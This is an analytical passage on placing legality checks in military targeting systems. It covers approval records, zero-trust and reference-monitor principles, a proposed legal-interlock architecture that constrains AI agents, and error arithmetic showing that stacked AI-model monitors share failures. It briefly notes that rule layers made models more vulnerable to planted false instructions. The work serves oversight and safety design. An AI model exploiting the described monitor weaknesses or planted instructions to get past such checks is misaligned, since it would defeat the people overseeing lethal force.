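US policy on these weapons is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, or a weapon to recognise protected signs or assess proportionality. Before development starts, senior officials must confirm that the design and intended use account for risks to anything that is not a target.

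The most relevant rule for a legality check requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. If the link has also failed, it must end the attack. The rule does not require a weapon to stop whenever it loses contact, so one that is still within its limits may be able to continue.

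The directive lists jamming, false signals, decoys, human error and software faults as possible causes of failure. Developers must reduce the chance and consequences of failure to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives". The directive states that this does not mean minimizing risk by never attacking, so the Pentagon accepts that some weapons will occasionally hit the wrong target.

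The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. By these definitions, the Harpy is autonomous and the SPICE-250 is semi-autonomous in its standard use. The SPICE-250 would apparently become autonomous, without any change to the hardware, if its user allowed it to pick a different target by itself.

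Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, including weapons that also have a semi-autonomous mode. The exceptions include operator-supervised defensive systems that attack equipment rather than people. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The directive does not cover mines or cyber tools.

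The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons for it, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

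The directive may soon change. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. No new version seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use, though a planner should confirm this first.

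US senator Gallego (2026) worried in a letter to the defense secretary that a rushed update could speed up fielding, shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He has some grounds for concern. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the January order on "any lawful use" of AI models was a sign that the Pentagon would reconsider earlier restraints.

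Others want to revise the directive for different reasons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. That would bring scrutiny to the stage where the Minab error apparently went unnoticed. It could also extend the directive's rules to software that has no flight to abort or area to stay inside, so the Pentagon would need to write separate requirements for that software.

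International talks have not produced a more precise standard. Sari reports that the June 2026 draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons calls for human judgement and control but not constant direct control, and that several delegations consider this idea too vague. A force that wants its weapons to stop at the edge of a set area, or when they lose contact over a town, will have to write those rules itself.

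## Linking the checks so that they judge the whole attack

A missile can refuse to launch on an expired approval only if its software has received the expiry time. Many other checks depend on facts from another node. An aircraft's crew need to know which bomb the damage estimate assumed, and a drone operator who sees a school bus arrive needs to know which attack to stop. A label such as "verified" or "approved" does not include these facts. Sending everyone the complete target folder would overload a crew who have three minutes, and would expose secret sources to people who do not need them. The approval record, the signed data that travels with a target, contains more than a label but less than the full folder. It lists who checked what, on what evidence, and when the result expires.

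### What the approval record contains

The table shows a record for the launcher beside the farmhouse. At 15:50 headquarters approves an attack with the aircraft's small bomb, which endangers people within 20 metres, including a margin for error. The farmhouse is 30 metres from the launcher.

| Field | Example | What a later node tests |
|---|---|---|
| Operation and record number | Operation 417, record 3, which replaces record 2 | Is this the latest record? |
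| Target identity | Six-wheeled rocket launcher, with a current image, position and track number | Is this the object in the sights, and is it at that position? |
| Evidence and its age | Rockets visible in the tubes at 15:44; unbroken drone video since; radar trace of a launch from this spot at 15:31 | Is each item within its own age limit? |
| Legal basis | Military objective by nature, to a standard of reasonable certainty | Does that standard satisfy this node's own rules? |
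| Expected civilian harm | 0.1 casualties, assuming three people in the farmhouse and nobody outdoors | Do the assumptions match what the node can see? |
| Weapon assumed | Small guided bomb with a stated fuze, approaching from the west | Does the aircraft carry this weapon, and can it approach that way? |
| Approver | Name, limit of authority and signature, with the legal adviser's advice | Is the signature genuine, and did this officer have the authority? |
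| Expiry | 16:10 | Will the bomb land before then? |
| Conditions that void it | The truck moves more than 10 metres towards the house; the drone loses sight of it; anyone comes outdoors | Has any of these happened, and is somebody watching for them? |

Identifying a target requires a position as well as a description. The crew at Kunduz had a description that also fitted the hospital. A record that limited the aim point to within 50 metres of the approved position would have stopped them from firing at the hospital without requesting a new record. Headquarters could then have checked the new position against the no-strike list before issuing one.

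Each item of evidence should keep the time stamp that its sensor gave it. The field for expected harm includes the assumptions behind the figure because a crew cannot redo a damage estimate in the cockpit, but they can see when an assumption no longer holds, such as when people have come into the yard. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that engineers can build safeguards for proportionality into software. An approval record does not require such safeguards, because it contains a person's judgement and the facts behind it, and software tests only whether those facts still hold.

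For each voiding condition, the staff should also name the node that will watch for it. "Void if the farmhouse becomes a clinic" protects nobody unless a node is checking whether the farmhouse has become one. If the staff cannot find a node to watch for a condition, they should shorten the expiry time or choose a weapon for which the condition does not matter.

### How a later node tests the record

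The aircraft's software first checks the record's digital signature, which is a number computed from the record and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. The software then checks that it has the latest version and that every field contains an entry, which for some fields can be "None known".

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the reason for refusing blank fields. When a system requires explicit permission, a design mistake tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which somebody soon notices. A mistake in a system that permits everything not on a forbidden list may go unnoticed, because it tends to let something through. An empty field should therefore stop the attack even if nothing in the other fields is alarming.

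Next, the software calculates whether the record will still be valid at impact. If the aircraft needs 11 minutes and receives its order at 16:00, the bomb would land at 16:11, one minute after the record expires. Checking only the time of the order would not reveal this. The software also compares the weapon in the record with the one on the aircraft, and the crew compare the image with their own view.

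Each voiding condition needs three possible answers: "has happened", "has not happened" and "cannot tell". If smoke hides the yard, the crew cannot tell whether anyone is outdoors, and software that treats this as "has not happened" would permit the attack even though someone may be there. The crew should instead ask the drone's operator, who may have a clearer view.

When a test fails, the software withholds the weapon's release and sends headquarters the reason. Staff then need to fix only what failed. If the evidence is too old, they get a new image, confirm that the other answers still hold and issue record 4. Restarting the whole approval after every refusal will give crews a strong reason to look for ways around the test.

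### Three principles from computer science

Computer scientists have long faced a similar problem, because a request in a network also passes through components that each have only part of the information. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every request to use a protected object must pass an authority check, a principle they called complete mediation. The principle applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use. Engineers call a mechanism that enforces it a reference monitor. The monitor must resist tampering, always run, and be small enough to test thoroughly.

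The check of the approval record should take place at the weapon's release, where every route to the target ends. It must also run after a restart, in manual mode and when the order arrives by voice. It should consist of simple comparisons, which engineers can test completely. An image-recognition model is far too large to test completely, so it should be a separate check whose failure cannot disable the approval check.

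Saltzer and Schroeder also warned against saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An approval record is a remembered result, so it needs an expiry time and a way for headquarters to cancel every copy.

The analogy with file access fails because a computer can decide whether a user may open a file by checking its own tables, while the lawfulness of an attack depends on facts outside the system, which the tables may record wrongly. Even a flawless reference monitor would approve an attack on a school if every field in its records described the school as a naval base. Wrongly refusing to open a file in an office also usually does less harm than wrongly blocking a lawful attack in a war.

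Another principle is that some functions can be completed only at the end points of a system. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, use the example of copying a file from one computer to another. Errors can occur on the disk, in memory, in the software or on the network, so a reliable network removes only some of them. The receiving computer should read back the stored copy, calculate its checksum (a short number that depends on the whole file) and return it to the sender, which compares it with the original's checksum. If the two differ, the computers copy the file again.

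"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" gives an example from MIT of what happens without this final comparison. A network there checked data on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed it was reliable. But the checks didn't cover copying inside a gateway, where one machine swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time, this corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings. At that rate, a faulty gateway would damage about one in 500 approval records of 2,000 bytes each, but the weapon's own test of the signature would catch the damage.

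The principle also applies to orders to stop. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a receipt for a message shows only that it arrived, while the sender usually needs to know whether the recipient acted on it. If headquarters cancels the attack, a receipt from the aircraft's radio is therefore not enough. Headquarters should wait for the crew to confirm that they have stopped, and keep trying to reach them by other routes until they do.

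Somebody has to compare the original observation at one end of an attack with the object in the sights at the other, however many staff have checked the target file in between. The analogy with file transfer is limited, because nobody can redo an attack on the wrong building the way a computer resends a file. A checksum also assumes that the original file is correct. If an analyst misidentified the target at the start, the crew's view may still match the analyst's picture perfectly. Checking the two ends is also not enough to judge proportionality, because the headquarters in the middle usually holds the information about military advantage. Saltzer and colleagues call their end-to-end argument a guideline and warn that designers must identify the ends with care.

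The third principle is to separate the place that makes a decision from the place that enforces it. NIST, the US standards agency, uses it in its 2020 guide to zero-trust architecture, an approach to network security in which no device is trusted merely because it is inside the network. A policy decision point grants or denies each request, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection. NIST compares the area past the enforcement point, where everything is implicitly trusted, to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed the same security checkpoint. It recommends making this area as small as possible by moving the controls closer to what they protect.

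As in NIST's design, a headquarters can decide on an attack and the weapon's software can then permit or prevent it. This puts the decision where the information is and the block where nobody can bypass it. It also means that approval to attack one target should not let a crew attack anything else they find nearby. The comparison fails when the link is lost. In NIST's design, an enforcement point that loses contact with the decision point cannot open new connections, which is inconvenient but usually safe, whereas a weapon that loses contact may already be in the air. Closing a connection also ends access immediately, but cancelling an approval two seconds before impact may only move the explosion closer to a farmhouse.

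### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these ideas in the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a proposed general system for controlling AI agents in business, government and defence. Each AI system would be registered under a legal person responsible for it. The documents that govern the AI system, such as rules of engagement or a mission plan, would keep their ordinary wording, but drafters would pair some paragraphs with coded rules. Each rule would state a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires.

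A component called the legal interlock tests each proposed act against these rules before the AI system can carry it out. It can allow the act, deny it, refer it to a named person or forward it to the control system responsible. If the person approves a referred act, the interlock permits only that act, so approval for the bomb would not cover a missile. The interlock then records which system acted, which rule and version applied, the result and the time. It adds a digest, a digital fingerprint that later shows whether anybody has changed the data.

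Machine-learning software may refuse an act that the coded rules permit, refer it or require another approval, but it cannot permit an act that the rules forbid. A force could adopt this restriction without the rest of the architecture. The restriction would not prevent wrongful refusals, so somebody must still be able to correct them.

The worked military case is a search-and-rescue drone in an imaginary state with Alps-like terrain. Its mission plan has four coded rules that run on dedicated hardware inside the drone and two that run at headquarters. The planners expect the mountains to cut the drone's link to headquarters. While out of contact, the drone tests each manoeuvre against its four rules and may act only within the limits the plan sets. When the link returns, the drone sends back its records, and headquarters applies the other two rules to them.

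That sequence suits a rescue drone better than a weapon. If headquarters finds after reconnection that the drone flew where it should not have, it can correct the next flight, but it cannot undo a strike. Every rule that might forbid an attack therefore has to be checked before release, either on the weapon or at a headquarters it can still reach. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, which will have to address this problem.

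They state that decisions about distinction and proportionality stay with the commander and the legal officer, and that a weapon under this system still needs an Article 36 review. They also acknowledge that a coded rule cannot prevent anything its drafters left out. For example, a rule that limits a weapon to one valley and one type of truck does not protect a family picnicking beside such a truck.

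There are no results yet for the architecture itself. A simulation is under way on a supercomputer, and the delay that the interlock adds to each act is still unmeasured. The paper's closest evidence comes from researchers at Flinders University, who put a simpler layer of fixed rules around four leading language models that gave advice for the public sector. Across about 12,600 scored responses, the layer improved every model's performance. This supports keeping the rules outside the model, but the researchers tested only single answers to questions. They excluded systems that carry out a series of actions, which an attack requires.

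### Joint approval

Blycha and colleagues also propose that some acts should need several approvals. Each officer's system holds part of a digital key and contributes it only after its own check has passed. The weapon cannot fire until it has received enough parts of the key. In their example, a commander and a legal officer must both approve a certain class of attack.

The idea is much older than AI. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to a bank's safe-deposit box with two keys, and to nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. When two people hold the keys, a single accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to defeat the safeguard.

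But two people who read the same false report can make the same mistake. The officers should therefore sign for different things and, where possible, look at different evidence first. An intelligence officer could sign for the identity of the truck, the legal adviser for the legal basis, and the commander for the decision to attack. All three signatures must refer to the same version of the record, because otherwise the adviser may have approved the use of a bomb while the commander approved a missile.

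The architecture lets drafters require a minimum number of approvals instead of all. Requiring two out of three keeps the system working if one officer is out of contact, but the missing officer might be the only one who has checked the target's identity. It is safer to specify which officers must approve and to name an equally trained deputy for each.

Giving a lawyer one of the keys would also change the lawyer's role, since legal advisers normally advise and commanders decide. A force that wants to keep that division could let the next higher commander give the missing approval after hearing the lawyer's objection. The objection would then delay the attack, but the lawyer would not have a permanent veto. Joint approval takes time, so it makes most sense for attacks near civilians or on fixed targets, and very little sense for a gun defending a ship against a missile.

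### One number and one node for the whole operation

Dividing a task can make each part look harmless. The safeguard is to connect the parts and make one node responsible for judging them together.

A shared operation number links the checks. When someone nominates the truck as a target, headquarters assigns the operation number 417 and links existing evidence to it. Every later request for an image, a translation, a damage estimate or a weapon must include that number. Routine work unrelated to an attack gets a different type of number, and the software does not accept its results in an approval record until an officer has reviewed and linked them. If a unit divides the operation, each part gets its own number and keeps the original.

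The headquarters that approves the attack is usually the best node to judge it as a whole, because it already brings together information on the target, the weapon and the expected harm. One named officer should be responsible for this judgment at any time and have the power to stop the attack. According to Blycha and colleagues, Australia's defence policy already requires an identifiable officer to be accountable for each AI-enabled function and units to document every transfer of that accountability. A similar rule would help ensure that an officer remains responsible for judging the whole attack when shifts change.

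This officer needs to look beyond one target. Suppose a town has two bridges, and two headquarters each plan to destroy one. Either attack alone would leave the residents a way out, but both together would trap them. Or an attack at noon may drive families into a barn next to the target of a one o'clock attack, when the damage estimate for the later attack assumed the barn would be empty. Such attacks may have different operation numbers, so the software should also search for other attacks planned nearby at around the same time.

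NIST draws the same distinction for computer networks. A system can judge each request separately, which is fast, or compare it with earlier requests, which can reveal a pattern. If an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day suddenly opens more than 100, the system should raise an alert, even though each request may look proper. In targeting, it might usefully raise an alert when a unit's requests repeatedly lack an operation number, or when a target returns under a new number after a refusal. Such patterns can have innocent explanations, such as a broken data link or new evidence, so someone should ask the unit about them before assuming wrongdoing.

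Concentrating this much in one place creates risks. NIST warns that anyone who can change the rules at the decision point may let through requests that should be denied, whether by mistake or on purpose. It recommends logging and auditing every change, and protecting the stored data, since an enemy who steals it learns how the network works. A military node that receives data on every operation would hold a list of planned targets, times and weapons, so it needs unusually strict protection and a backup elsewhere. The sensor and the weapon should keep their own checks, so that a fault in this node does not disable every check.

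### Secrecy, jamming and allies

Saltzer and Schroeder advised giving each user only the access needed for the job, citing the military's need-to-know rule as an example. An approval record can follow this principle because a crew rarely need to see the evidence. The record can give them a condition such as "void if the truck leaves the yard", which reveals nothing about the informant who reported the rockets. Software can replace the informant's name with a code, so that reviewers can still see when two reports share a source. A cryptographic hash of the secret file lets investigators confirm later that they have the same file the approver saw. Because the crew cannot judge the evidence themselves, the record must name someone who has.

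Jamming makes it harder to choose how long an approval should last. A jammed weapon can still carry the record and test most of it, but it cannot receive a cancellation. Blycha and colleagues explain that, in their system, the expiry time then sets the longest period for which anyone can rely on a cancelled approval. With ten-minute approvals, that limit is ten minutes, but a loitering munition that searches for two hours would need 11 renewals, and jamming could block any of them. A longer approval may be reasonable over open sea, where little is likely to change, but not over a town. The clocks also have to agree, because a weapon whose clock is three minutes slow would accept every approval for three minutes too long.

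The record need not be the main source of delay, because software can copy times, positions and weapon types from existing data and compare them very quickly. People take longer, so headquarters should ask them only to make judgements and settle conflicts that the software leaves unresolved. New systems will also reject some proper requests until staff correct the settings, as NIST warns about zero-trust networks. A force should work through these errors in exercises, because crews who first encounter them in battle will probably demand a switch to turn the checks off.

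Allies may use different formats as well as different laws. Suppose a headquarters three hours ahead of universal time writes an approval's expiry time as "16:10", meaning local time, and an ally's software reads it as universal time. The approval would then last three hours too long. Checking the signature would not catch the error, because nobody altered the record. The ally's software should send back the essential fields as it interpreted them, and headquarters should compare them with the original before the crew may fire. If the ally has only a radio, the crew can read back the target's position, the weapon, the expiry time and the conditions that void the approval.

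Blycha and colleagues propose that each ally's interlock run the same shared rules, including national restrictions. If two allies' systems cannot run identical code, the written agreement governs, and the architecture compares the systems' results after the act. For an attack, the allies should use joint approval instead, so that the weapon is held back if the two systems' results differ.

### Forged records and empty formalities

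A signature shows which key somebody used, but not whether its owner used it willingly or told the truth. An enemy might steal a key or capture a device that holds one, and an insider can sign a false record with a genuine key. Headquarters needs a quick way to cancel lost keys, and joint approval makes one stolen key less useful. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised interlock could also forge or suppress its own records. Numbering the records consecutively helps to reveal missing ones. Keeping copies at a separate node makes the records harder to rewrite, particularly if the ally or service that runs the node has no interest in hiding a mistake.

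An official label can increase the damage from false information. In another Flinders study that Blycha and colleagues cite, a rule layer presented every source in its register as authoritative, and the models became more vulnerable to false instructions planted in those sources than without the layer. Adding a further integrity check and another required field removed the problem in the affected cases. In targeting, an analyst or AI model that receives a signed record should still check its contents.

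Stop messages should not require a valid signature, because people under attack won't have one. A call like the ones from the hospital in Kunduz should trigger an immediate pause where that is safe, while someone compares the caller's location with current attacks. An enemy could make false calls, so the pause should be short and a person should decide whether to extend it. Restarting the attack should still require a valid record.

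The record may also become a formality. An officer with 200 approvals to complete can paste the same legal basis into all of them, and each will pass a test for blank fields. Blycha and colleagues note that heavy workloads can make human review reflexive. Their system would record each approval under a person's name and, if there were too many referrals, restrict what the AI system may do or require a second approver. They accept that no architecture can guarantee that a person thinks carefully.

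A well-designed form can help a little. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people make errors when they translate their intentions into an unfamiliar language, so the fields should use the words that targeting staff already use. Software should fill in the measurements but leave the judgement fields blank, because a suggested answer is easy to accept. A specific entry such as "Rockets visible in the tubes at 15:44" is harder to paste into 200 records than "confirmed military objective", and a reviewer can compare it with the video. Reviewers should regularly trace a random sample of records back to the original evidence, including records of attacks that went well, because a careless approval often causes no harm and nobody would otherwise look at it.

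## A worked placement for one strike, with error rates and tests

The strike in this section is invented, including its distances, times and error rates. At 14:00 an army drone films what looks like a rocket launcher parked 90 metres from a clinic. A nomination tool proposes it as a target at 14:02, and a joint headquarters approves the attack at 14:10. By 14:12 a navy ship 180 kilometres away is ready to fire a missile that would land at 14:24. The clinic has closed for lunch and reopens at 14:30, so after a long delay more people would be near the target.

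The missile endangers people within 60 metres of where it lands, and the staff add 10 metres for error. The clinic is outside that 70-metre radius, but part of a road is inside it. The damage estimate leaves out secondary explosions, so the commander has to weigh that risk separately.

### Who checks what, and until when

| Legal question | Who answers it | Valid until | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
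| Does the target have special protection? | Headquarters software, using the no-strike list; the ship repeats the comparison | The list or the aim point changes | Block |
| Is the evidence reliable? | The nomination tool checks ages and origins; an analyst checks independence | 14:30 | Return to the analyst for new evidence |
| Is it a military objective? | The commander, with legal advice | 14:30, with the evidence behind it | Hold and reassess |
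| Do the rules of engagement allow the attack? | Headquarters for the operation; the ship for the navy's own orders | Either set of orders changes | Block and refer to whoever issued the order |
| Would another target bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians? | Headquarters | 14:30, or when a new target appears | Hold and compare again |
| Which weapon and method would do least harm to civilians? | Headquarters, with data from the ship | Anyone changes the missile, fuze or approach | Block until there is a new approval |
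| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | The commander, using the drone's count of people in the circle | 14:17 | Hold before launch; divert after it |
| Must the attacker warn civilians? | Headquarters | 14:30, when the clinic reopens | Refer to the commander |
| Is this the object that was assessed? | The drone operator, by watching the truck without a break | The drone loses sight of it | Hold before launch; divert after it |
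| Must the attack stop? | The drone operator watches and may order a halt; the ship transmits it | 14:23:50, the last useful moment | Divert to an empty field |

The headquarters answers most of the questions, but the drone operator has to keep two of the answers current until the missile lands. He therefore needs a direct line to the ship and the authority to stop the attack without asking permission first.

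### The approval that expires in flight

The judgement on civilian harm expires before the missile would land. The drone's camera needs a narrow view to follow the truck, so the operator widens it only every few minutes to count the people in the circle. Headquarters accepts each count for five minutes. A count at 14:12 expires at 14:17, but the missile would land at 14:24. The ship's software checks whether the approval will still be valid at impact, so it blocks the launch.

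Headquarters could raise the limit to 15 minutes. The software would then allow the launch, but nobody would have learned more about who is on the road. A longer limit makes sense only if something has changed on the ground, such as troops closing the road.

The commander could instead allow the launch only if an officer must renew the approval while the missile is in flight. The missile needs about six seconds to turn far enough to land in an empty field 400 metres away. The signal may take another two seconds, and the officer needs perhaps 20 to study the picture and decide, so the last useful count is at about 14:23:30. If no renewal arrives by 14:23:50, the missile should turn away by itself, so that it lands in the field if the signal is jammed.

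That leaves half a minute in which nobody can react to a new arrival. A person can walk about 40 metres in that time, so the operator should count everyone within 110 metres of the launcher. This larger area includes the clinic's front door, so one nurse stepping outside could stop the attack.

An aircraft with a small bomb could strike at 14:28. The bomb endangers people within 20 metres, allowing for error. With the same half-minute gap, a count out to 60 metres would be enough, and the clinic is 30 metres beyond that. The aircraft is probably the better choice if the launcher is likely to stay put. If it is about to fire on a town, four minutes may matter more, and the commander might reasonably choose the missile with a renewal in flight. He could also wait for the truck to leave the clinic, at the risk of losing it.

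### Four checks on 10,000 nominations

The example shows who should run each check, but not how many unlawful attacks would get past all of them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 nominations are unlawful, and each of four checks catches 80 percent of the unlawful ones it receives. If the checks' errors are independent, an average of 20 unlawful nominations get past the first check, four past the second, 0.8 past the third and 0.16 past the fourth. At that rate, about one unlawful nomination would pass all four checks for every 60,000 nominations the force processed.

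Multiplying error rates in this way makes almost any stack of safeguards look excellent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which several techniques, each with a 1 percent chance of failure, reduce the combined risk to one in ten billion. That figure is correct only if the failures are independent.

Now suppose that ten of the 100 unlawful nominations come from one outdated survey, which still shows ten former barracks as occupied. All four checks rely on the survey, so all ten nominations pass. An expected 0.14 nominations from the other 90 also pass, which makes the total about 10, more than 60 times the earlier figure. Testing the checks one at a time would barely reveal the problem, because each check's catch rate falls only from 80 to 72 percent.

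A fifth check that uses the same survey lowers the total from 10.14 to 10.03. At Minab, too, the school "continued to be revalidated", according to the Office of Sen. Kaine. A fifth check that uses fresh images and catches 80 percent of errors would lower the total to about 2.

US practice already includes a check of this kind. When target data is old, officers are supposed to consult images from a separate organisation, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*. The check helps only if the image is recent. The analyst should also describe the site before seeing its old label, because someone expecting a barracks could mistake a playground for a parade ground.

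Shared old records are a realistic worry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the main US target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

A catch rate of 80 percent may also be too high. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are old and measure recognition, not legality. But if bad weather cut the catch rate of all four checks to 30 percent, 24 of the 100 unlawful nominations would pass every check, even if the checks' errors were independent.

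### False alarms and reviewer hours

Each check also stops some lawful attacks. If each stops 2 percent of the lawful nominations that reach it, again independently, the four together stop about 770 of the 9,900 lawful nominations. The table assumes that a reviewer spends 20 minutes on every stopped nomination, lawful or not.

| Arrangement | Unlawful nominations that pass | Lawful nominations stopped | Reviewer hours |
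|---|---|---|---|
| Four checks, all errors independent | 0.16 | 769 | 289 |
| Four checks, ten errors from a shared record | 10.1 | 769 | 286 |
| A fifth check on the same record | 10.0 | 951 | 347 |
| A fifth check with fresh images of every target | 2.0 | 951 | 350 |
| A fifth check with fresh images of the 1,000 targets with the oldest records | 2.1 | 787 | 295 |

The fifth check on the same record takes 61 extra hours and stops almost no more unlawful nominations. Reviewing fresh images of every target takes about 64 extra hours and stops eight more unlawful nominations, which is eight hours of review for each one stopped. If all ten errors are among the 1,000 oldest records, reviewing fresh images for only those records stops nearly as many in about nine extra hours. It also requires far fewer new images, and the table does not count the resources needed to obtain them.

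If all the nominations arrive in one day, 286 hours of review require 36 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per nomination, the time Israeli officers reportedly spent on those from Lavender, review would take less than five hours. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that self-imposed haste does not excuse skipping precautions when using AI targeting tools, and the ICRC makes the same point about fast autonomous weapons. A force short of reviewers should therefore attack fewer targets.

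Hurried reviewers can also undo some of the checks' benefit. Only about one in ten stopped nominations is unlawful, so reviewers soon learn to expect false alarms. If they wrongly release a tenth of the 90 unlawful nominations that the four checks stop, nine more go ahead, almost as many as get through because of the outdated survey.

### When the checks are AI models

Using several AI models as separate checks gives less protection than their number suggests. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on risky actions by AI agents, such as deleting a database. Two models that each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions missed 5.2 percent together. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed 1.1 percent. Fixed rules combined with one model missed 1.3 percent.

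*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise calculates that a panel of nine models was worth about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 test items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Buying from several suppliers probably helps a little, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Although none of these experiments involved targeting, they give a planner good reason to combine a model with a fixed rule or a new observation before adding a second model.

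### How nuclear engineers measure shared failures

Nuclear plants have backup pumps and generators, but these are of little use if one cause disables them all. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts in the United States measure this risk. They count the failures in a group of components and calculate the share in which a given number failed together from the same cause. For one class of motor-driven pumps installed in pairs, about 1.1 percent of failures involve both pumps. The share rises to about 3.5 percent when the cause is environmental, such as heat or vibration.

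A force could calculate the same kind of ratio for its legality checks by dividing the number of unlawful nominations that all four checks miss by the number that at least one misses. With independent errors in the example, at least one check misses 59 of the 100 unlawful nominations and all four miss 0.16, a ratio of 0.3 percent. With the outdated survey, at least one check misses 63 and all four miss about 10, a ratio of 16 percent. The rise from 0.3 to 16 percent is much easier to notice than a fall in each check's catch rate from 80 to 72 percent.

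Staff do not need statistics for a dependency they already know about. Ma and colleagues distinguish unexplained joint failures from cases in which one digital controller affects several components, and say that analysts should model the controller's role explicitly. Similarly, if four checks read the same database, the planner's diagram should show that database as a single point of failure.

To find less obvious connections, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that resemble each other in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A planner could do something similar by listing each legality check's data source, software supplier, staff and working conditions, and looking for repeated entries. Two analysts using different databases may still make the same mistakes if both are in the 20th hour of a shift.

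US nuclear plants recorded 164 common-cause failures in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues warn that having fewer failures makes the rates harder to estimate. The problem is worse for a military, which should not wait for enough unlawful strikes to produce reliable statistics and so has to create the errors itself in tests.

### Testing a placement

The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many get through. Testers should plant them where real errors begin, for example by relabeling a hospital as a barracks in a training copy of the target database. A false address typed into the final approval form would test only the last check and would not expose the outdated survey.

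Fifty planted errors are enough to reveal a serious problem. If a tenth of such errors pass all four checks, the testers should see about five, whereas independent errors would produce almost none. Showing that a placement is good takes many more. If none of the 50 pass, the true rate could still be about 6 percent. To be reasonably confident that it is below 1 percent, the testers would need about 300 planted errors with none passing. These figures hold only if the planted errors resemble real ones.

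Staff should know that such tests happen, but not which targets are false. Every planted target needs a hidden mark that makes the weapon's software reject it, and the testers should prove that the mark works before they plant any targets.

In an exercise based on the invented strike, testers could cut the link between the drone and headquarters at the worst moment, 14:20, and see whether the missile heads for the field on time. They should also delay messages by 90 seconds, because staff notice a dead link but may mistake an old picture for a current one. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of the Large Hadron Collider, Sakharov (2026) stresses that safety rules must cover the transitions between states as well as the states themselves. For a kill web, this means testing shift changes, weapon substitutions and the switch to a backup headquarters.

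Replaying past strikes tests the placement against real mistakes. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) discusses Kunduz, Minab and an August 2021 US strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after US forces misidentified them. Testers should give each node only the information it had at the time, and change names and maps so that staff do not recognise the case. They also need to include many lawful strikes, because otherwise a placement that blocks every strike would get a perfect score.

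A good replay requires a thorough record of the strike. The US military's third-stage review would be a natural source, because in it analysts go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen reports that the first two stages for Minab were complete within a week, but they dealt with basic questions, such as whether the strike had hit the intended target.

Replays cannot reveal a kind of failure that has never happened. Sakharov describes a 2008 accident at the collider in which an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate far above the worst case that engineers had considered credible. Human Rights Watch says that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. Assaad and Dorsey argue that simulations cannot fully reproduce a battlefield, and that testing has to continue throughout a system's life, including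 after software updates.

Overrides are easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether they were justified. If officers override 98 percent of one type of warning, either the warning is usually wrong or the officers are ignoring it. To find out, the force can pick 50 overridden warnings at random and have a separate team examine each target using new evidence. If 48 of the targets were lawful, the check needs repair. If 20 were unlawful, the force should change who may override the warning.

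The time from warning to halt should be measured from the moment anyone learns of a problem until the weapon has turned away. The slowest cases matter more than the average. If nine halts in ten take less than four minutes but the tenth takes nine minutes, a warning more than three minutes into the 12-minute flight may come too late. The 19 minutes that passed at Kunduz is longer than this missile's whole flight.

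The halt should also work when the software that runs the attack has crashed. ATLAS, one of the collider's main experiments, has a safety system that can shut down equipment independently of the routine controls, as Sakharov describes. A separate radio channel that carries only stop orders would serve the same purpose, and the testers should try it with the main system switched off.

### Signs of a bad placement

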